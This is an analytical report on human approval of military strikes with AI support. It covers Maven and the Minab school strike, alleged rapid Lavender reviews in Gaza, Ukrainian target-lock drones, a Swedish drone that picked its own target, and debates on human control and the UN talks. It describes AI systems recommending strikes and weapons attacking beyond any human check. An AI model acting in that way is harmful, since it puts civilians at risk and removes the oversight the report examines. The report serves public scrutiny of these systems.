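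Early official accounts can be wrong too. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the airliner was diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour, but it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. Recordings corrected these errors, but the Vincennes's tapes did not preserve what Rogers and his adviser, the two people whose attention mattered most, did at their consoles. Investigators had to rely on testimony for that.

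Four cases are also too few to isolate the effect of one design feature. Other ships had the same large screens, also without altitude, and did not shoot down airliners. The captain of the Sides judged the same aircraft correctly, but he was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not flying towards his ship.

The most serious gap in accident files is that they omit correct refusals, the cases in which an operator was presented with a wrong target and did not fire. Suppose operators using one layout face 1,000 wrong targets and fire at 10, while operators using another face 100 and fire at 5. The first layout produces twice as many accidents, but its failure rate is 1%, against 5% for the second. The safer layout therefore looks worse in files that contain only the accidents.

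Refusals sometimes come to light by chance. The Register quotes a witness who saw a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, run in shouting "Don't shoot!" Wrongful strikes can also stay hidden. The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike until journalists investigated what the driver had done that day. Without their work, it might still be counted as a success.

Armed forces could collect better evidence about encounters that end without a shot. The exhibits in the Vincennes inquiry include an analysis of challenges and warnings to aircraft over the previous month, so at least some such records existed even then. A weapon that already logs button presses could also save the last minute of its sensor feed whenever an operator refuses or breaks off an engagement.

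## Approval of strikes in systems now in use, and the dispute over its worth

Armed forces publish little about how people approve strikes, so most of what outsiders know comes from press reports, officials' remarks and companies' accounts of their own products. These are weaker evidence than an inquiry with recordings. Four cases are documented well enough to compare. Maven is the US military's main software for planning strikes. Lavender is a program that, according to Israeli intelligence officers, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some Ukrainian drones fly the last stretch to a target on their own after an operator locks onto it. In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone chose its own target within limits people had set.

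| Case | Last human decision | What the person has to go on | Chance to abort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise missile strike planned with Maven | Approving the target, then ordering the launch | Database entries, maps and stored pictures | Until launch, and afterwards only if the missile can be redirected |
| Gaza strike on a person Lavender had marked (alleged) | An officer's approval | A name, a file and the location of a house | Until the weapon is released |
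| Ukrainian drone with target lock | Locking onto the target | Live video, sometimes from far away | While the radio link lasts |
| Swedish test drone | Pressing start | A map and the mission's limits | Throughout, because a pilot stood by with a live link |

### Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it this way at Palantir's own conference in March 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He said Maven had also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and had drawn up attack plans that specified the munitions. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*,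 staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, and work that took hours or days now takes minutes.

Putting the evidence and the planning tools in one program follows the display principles discussed earlier. But much of what a planner sees about a fixed building comes from records that can be years old, so the planner may look at the evidence when approving the target and still be relying on outdated information.

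### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

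The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's study of satellite images, reports that it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. According to Just Security, American military records still listed it as part of the base, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters for the region, reportedly used those records to produce coordinates without checking them against current images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in a 2019 note that went unseen.

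Accounts of AI's part in the error differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and blamed people instead. Semafor's sources also blamed people. By October, according to EconoTimes, people involved in the military's internal review had told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended attacking the school on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts.

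Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a smaller role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. It is not publicly established whether Claude had any part in the choice of the school.

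Most of these accounts can be true together. People failed to correct an old label, the software passed it on as a recommendation, and other people approved the recommendation. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that settles little, because a reviewer who looked the building up in the same records would have found that they agreed with Maven, whose information apparently came from there. Semafor similarly argues that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones.

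Analysts would have had time to make that comparison. If each site took ten minutes, 1,000 sites would take one analyst 167 hours, or a team of 40 about four hours. Buildings don't move, so much of the work could have been done weeks before the war.

An abort was unlikely by then. Just Security reports that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact, and the second strike hit that room. Someone watching live video might have seen children and tried to divert the next missile, but it does not appear to be public whether anyone was watching or whether there was time to divert it.

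Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the new software compares records with recent pictures and public websites. If it draws on the same records as Maven, it will repeat the errors Maven makes because of them. According to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, the investigating officer submitted a first version of the official findings in April, and Central Command had held onto it since. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

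### The hearing in Washington

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that cannot pass laws, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, against the background of Minab. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses argued AI can shape the decisions leading to a strike while a person stays formally responsible for the last one. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. She also said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

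Oliverio notes that the Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal, and that its 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military work around AI.

Testimony of this kind identifies a risk but does not measure it, and faster planning does not necessarily mean worse checking. If software cuts list-making from three hours to ten minutes, analysts could use the time saved to compare satellite pictures, or the commander could ask for a longer list. Commanders have a reason to ask for the longer list when success is defined as speed in their strategy.

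### Target reviews in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried approval comes from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army had used Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample by hand, found that about 10% of the names were wrong, and approved wide use of the list anyway.

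The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the military's own rules.

The two accounts differ more over how people used the software than over the software itself. A database that is officially an aid can become a list of targets if officers under pressure stop examining what it produces. Records of how long each review took and how many names officers rejected would help show which account is right, but Israel does not appear to have published any. Without them, the 20-second figure rests on one officer's testimony and is not a measured average.

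If the testimony is accurate, the check was close to useless for its main purpose. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 errors, and confirming that each person was male would catch only the women among them. It would miss a civilian man who had a militant's name or old telephone.

The officers also said that the army often struck people in their homes, and that some time could pass between the alert that a man had come home and the bombing. One recalled attacks on houses where the target was absent. The army could abort a strike until the bomb fell, but only if someone checked the house again. Another officer said of the software, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is only one remark, but it fits Cummings's idea of a moral buffer.

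### Target lock in Ukraine

Operators of Ukraine's semi-autonomous drones approve the target shortly before the attack, and AI takes over for the final run, according to the newsletter Turing Post's *What is Defense AI?*. This is mainly because jamming can cut the operator's link as the drone gets close. Drones under full human control are still far more common and cause most battlefield wounds, according to a press report reposted as *Ukranian Drones*. At the time of that report, no drone in the war was known to automate every step of a mission.

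CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that a drone with onboard target recognition can lock on from up to 2 kilometres away. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, the drone would take 80 seconds to cover that distance, enough time for a person walking at 1.4 metres per second to move 112 metres. If the drone locks on at its maximum range and then loses its link, the operator is blind for about 60 times as long as when reaching for the far button in the earlier worked example. Rearranging the control station cannot shorten that time.

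The picture at the moment of locking may also be poor. A vehicle 6 metres long, seen side-on from 2 kilometres, would be about 4 pixels wide in a video image 1,280 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees. Zooming in to 10 degrees would make it 22 pixels wide, enough to show a vehicle but hardly enough to show whose it is. Operators who lock on from 200 metres see far more, and the drone then flies without their control for only 8 seconds, but jamming may already have cut them off by that point. They therefore have a reason to lock early, even though waiting would help them judge the target better.

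Both sides face claims that they have used autonomous weapons. AI Directory's *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers* summarises a New Scientist report on a manufacturer's claim that its autonomous drones killed soldiers in a test. A Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that his unit used only semi-autonomous tools, with a person picking the target and starting the attack.

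The allegation against Russia concerns an attack on 6 July 2026, when a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and its debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Investigators can learn from wreckage what software was on board, but it is harder to establish that nobody had chosen the petrol station before the link dropped. These investigators also belong to one side in the war.

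### From a target to a zone

In the Swedish test, the human choice came earlier still and covered more. A small drone flew over a test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with an explosive. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), retelling a TechRadar article, reports that people had set the mission's limits and one of them pressed a button to start it. The headline of the TechRadar article, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), also mentions a map drawn by humans. A pilot stood by with a continuous link and never intervened.

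The drone was BAE Systems' ALMA, running AI from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises "full autonomy" without continuous radio links. The design therefore doesn't need the standby pilot, who was a precaution for the test, and an army could field the same drone with nobody able to call it back. InternetUA points out that a similar weapon, Israel's Harpy, has been in service since the 1990s and can find and attack radars whose positions nobody knew at launch. But the Harpy looks for a radar signal, and few civilian objects emit anything similar, while ALMA compared the value of things it saw.

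Pressing start on such a drone is still a release confirmation of a kind. The person confirms an area, a period and a description of what may be attacked, but has no sensor feed of the target because there is no target yet. The quality of the decision depends on how well the person can predict what will enter the area. Suppose a civilian vehicle resembling the target enters once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters during the mission is about 22% if it lasts half an hour and about 86% if it lasts four hours. The operator presses the same button in both cases, so the display beside it would need to show the time limit and the recent traffic at least as clearly as the map.

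### Time, understanding and the power to intervene

Campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" since 2013, when the British group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an influential version in 2015, in which people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, they have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and the weapon is tested and its operators are trained. Advocates usually add that the person needs time to decide and a real ability to stop the attack.

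Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for diplomats, extends the concern from weapons to software that influences whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians. The group's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), delivered to a committee of the Irish parliament, argues that machines would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they cannot read tone of voice or body language as people can. It says machines would find it even harder to judge whether civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain, since that judgment is subjective and has to fit a changing situation.

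This argument is strong for a soldier at a checkpoint but weaker for most of the operators in this section. The planner of a cruise missile strike hears no voices, and an operator looking at a target 4 pixels wide sees no body language. Human judgment needs information, so the argument supports better feeds and closer observation as much as it supports having a person press the button. Advocates can accept this, because a person with no usable information fails their test anyway. On the reported facts, Minab fails the test for lack of understanding and the alleged Gaza reviews fail it for lack of time, although a human approved the strikes in both cases.

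It is less clear whether the Ukrainian drones pass the test. A person chooses a specific target from live video, but can no longer intervene if the link drops. If the test requires that a person be able to intervene until impact, it rules out these drones, along with most artillery shells and many older missiles. If it requires this only until launch, it allows a drone that flies alone for 80 seconds. Advocates disagree about which of these the test should require, and governments that dislike the phrase use the disagreement as a reason to avoid it.

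### Appropriate judgment

The United States prefers to ask for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of Directive 3000.09, rather than control. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that an operator who could control every aspect of a weapon, but was only "reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" that the weapon recommended, would exercise little judgment, if any. It concluded that control is the wrong requirement, since a commander who thinks carefully before firing a homing missile uses more judgment than someone who steers every weapon by hand without thinking.

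The example is a good one, but it also weakens the United States' case as well as supporting it. If reflexive approval involves little judgment, then "a human made the final call" does not defend the Minab strike until someone shows what that human considered. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name, as alleged in Gaza, would also fail the American test.

The advocates' objection that nobody defines "appropriate" is still valid, because the American paper gives no way to tell whether an operator considered a strike or approved it by reflex. Exercises could help show the difference. If trainers slipped 50 known wrong targets into a long list and a unit approved 45 of them, few people would call its judgment appropriate, even without an agreed definition. But a requirement for "appropriate" judgment does not oblige a government to run such a test or publish the result.

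### Certifying the weapon beforehand

Cummings thinks both sides look for control at the wrong moment. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), an article that draws on her time as a Navy fighter pilot, she points out that "meaningful human control" might mean launching a weapon, watching it until impact or being able to abort. All of these can require people to do things they are bad at. Even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act, and operators under time pressure overlook relevant information.

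She compares two American errors. In 1994, fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. The pilots could see their targets but had little time, and one inquiry counted 130 human errors behind the accident. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates. The bomb hit the coordinates it was given, and the pilot had little chance of noticing that they were wrong.

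From this she concludes that the most meaningful human decision is choosing in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. She proposes two layers of certification. Senior people would certify that the target is legitimate, and engineers would prove through strict testing that the weapon can identify and engage it better than people could in similar circumstances. In her view, machine learning was far below that standard in 2019, so humans should keep identifying moving targets. If machines ever meet the standard, she thinks armed forces will be obliged to use them. She would also end American weapons makers' legal protection from claims over battlefield accidents.

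Minab closely resembles the embassy bombing. In both, a precise weapon hit a fixed building because the information about it was wrong, and moving the final release control would have made no difference. This supports her view that the approval of the target matters most. Minab also exposes a gap in her scheme. She treats fixed, well-mapped targets as low in uncertainty and names the Tomahawk as a weapon that already meets her standard for them, but Just Security identifies the missile that struck the school as a Tomahawk. The building's use had changed, though its location had not, so certification would have to cover the age of the records as well as the accuracy of the missile. She also expects responsibility for such mistakes to be clear, yet eight months after Minab the Pentagon had published no findings about who was responsible.

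Engineers need about 3,000 error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000. CSIS describes Ukrainian drone software as quick to update and retrain for changing battlefield conditions, and each retraining could in principle require the trials again. An army would then have to choose between flying outdated software while it waited for the trials and using a new version that hadn't been through them. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, but one successful attack on a Swedish test range is far too little evidence to establish such a low error rate.

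Testing cannot settle the disagreement between Human Rights Watch and Cummings, because part of Human Rights Watch's objection to letting machines decide is ethical. The group would probably object even to a system with a perfect score. Cummings would reply that people killed by a tired pilot's mistake are no better off because a human made it.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace control with a looser relationship. They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and that it stops armed forces from gaining the military advantages of AI. Their model is mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the intended result and the acceptable risks, and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry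 it out. The commander also assigns roles, sets constraints and monitors progress.

The Swedish test fits this description fairly well, since people set the limits and the drone chose the vehicle. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), an account of trials with Australian and American troops, similarly compares human control of a drone swarm to giving orders to a soldier.

The comparison with soldiers is also the weak point. A lieutenant told to stop vehicles on a road will understand without being told that the commander didn't mean a school bus, and can ask, refuse or be tried afterwards. Mission command works because the commander can rely on this. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede the problem. They answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command, which include mutual trust and disciplined initiative. They also quote Australian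 doctrine, which makes trust depend on competence at the assigned task. Somebody would have to demonstrate that competence before an operation, which leads back to Cummings's certification.

Their criticism of meaningful human control applies mainly to its strictest versions. Horowitz and Scharre's version requires only that someone make an informed decision about using a weapon, not that they steer it. A commander who sets a small area, a short time and a narrow class of targets might satisfy it. The real disagreement is over how large the area and how long the period can be before nobody can foresee what the weapon will attack, and neither the concept of command nor that of control settles this.

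It would also change what the interface has to do. Puscas considers the means to watch and override a system critical, but a commander who gives intent to a swarm also needs to see, before pressing start, how the software has interpreted the order. If the order excludes vehicles near a school, the map should show which school the software has identified and what distance it treats as near.

### The talks at the United Nations

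Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Hepworth and colleagues note that the governments' expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term. Much like "appropriate" in the American wording, "context-appropriate" leaves open how much human involvement is required.

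The group was more concrete in its 2023 report, which says that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits matter more for a drone assigned a zone than for one assigned a target, and an outsider could at least check whether an army had set them.

The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text. It was asked to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding, and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. The five states that voted against it included the United States, Russia and Israel,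 which are among the governments whose agreement would matter most.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the most controversial approvals. People approved the targets in Minab and, by both sides' accounts, in Gaza, so software such as Maven would probably count as decision support and fall outside the treaty. Governments discussed the wider subject of AI in the military domain in separate informal exchanges in June 2026. Those exchanges, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing, were not treaty negotiations.
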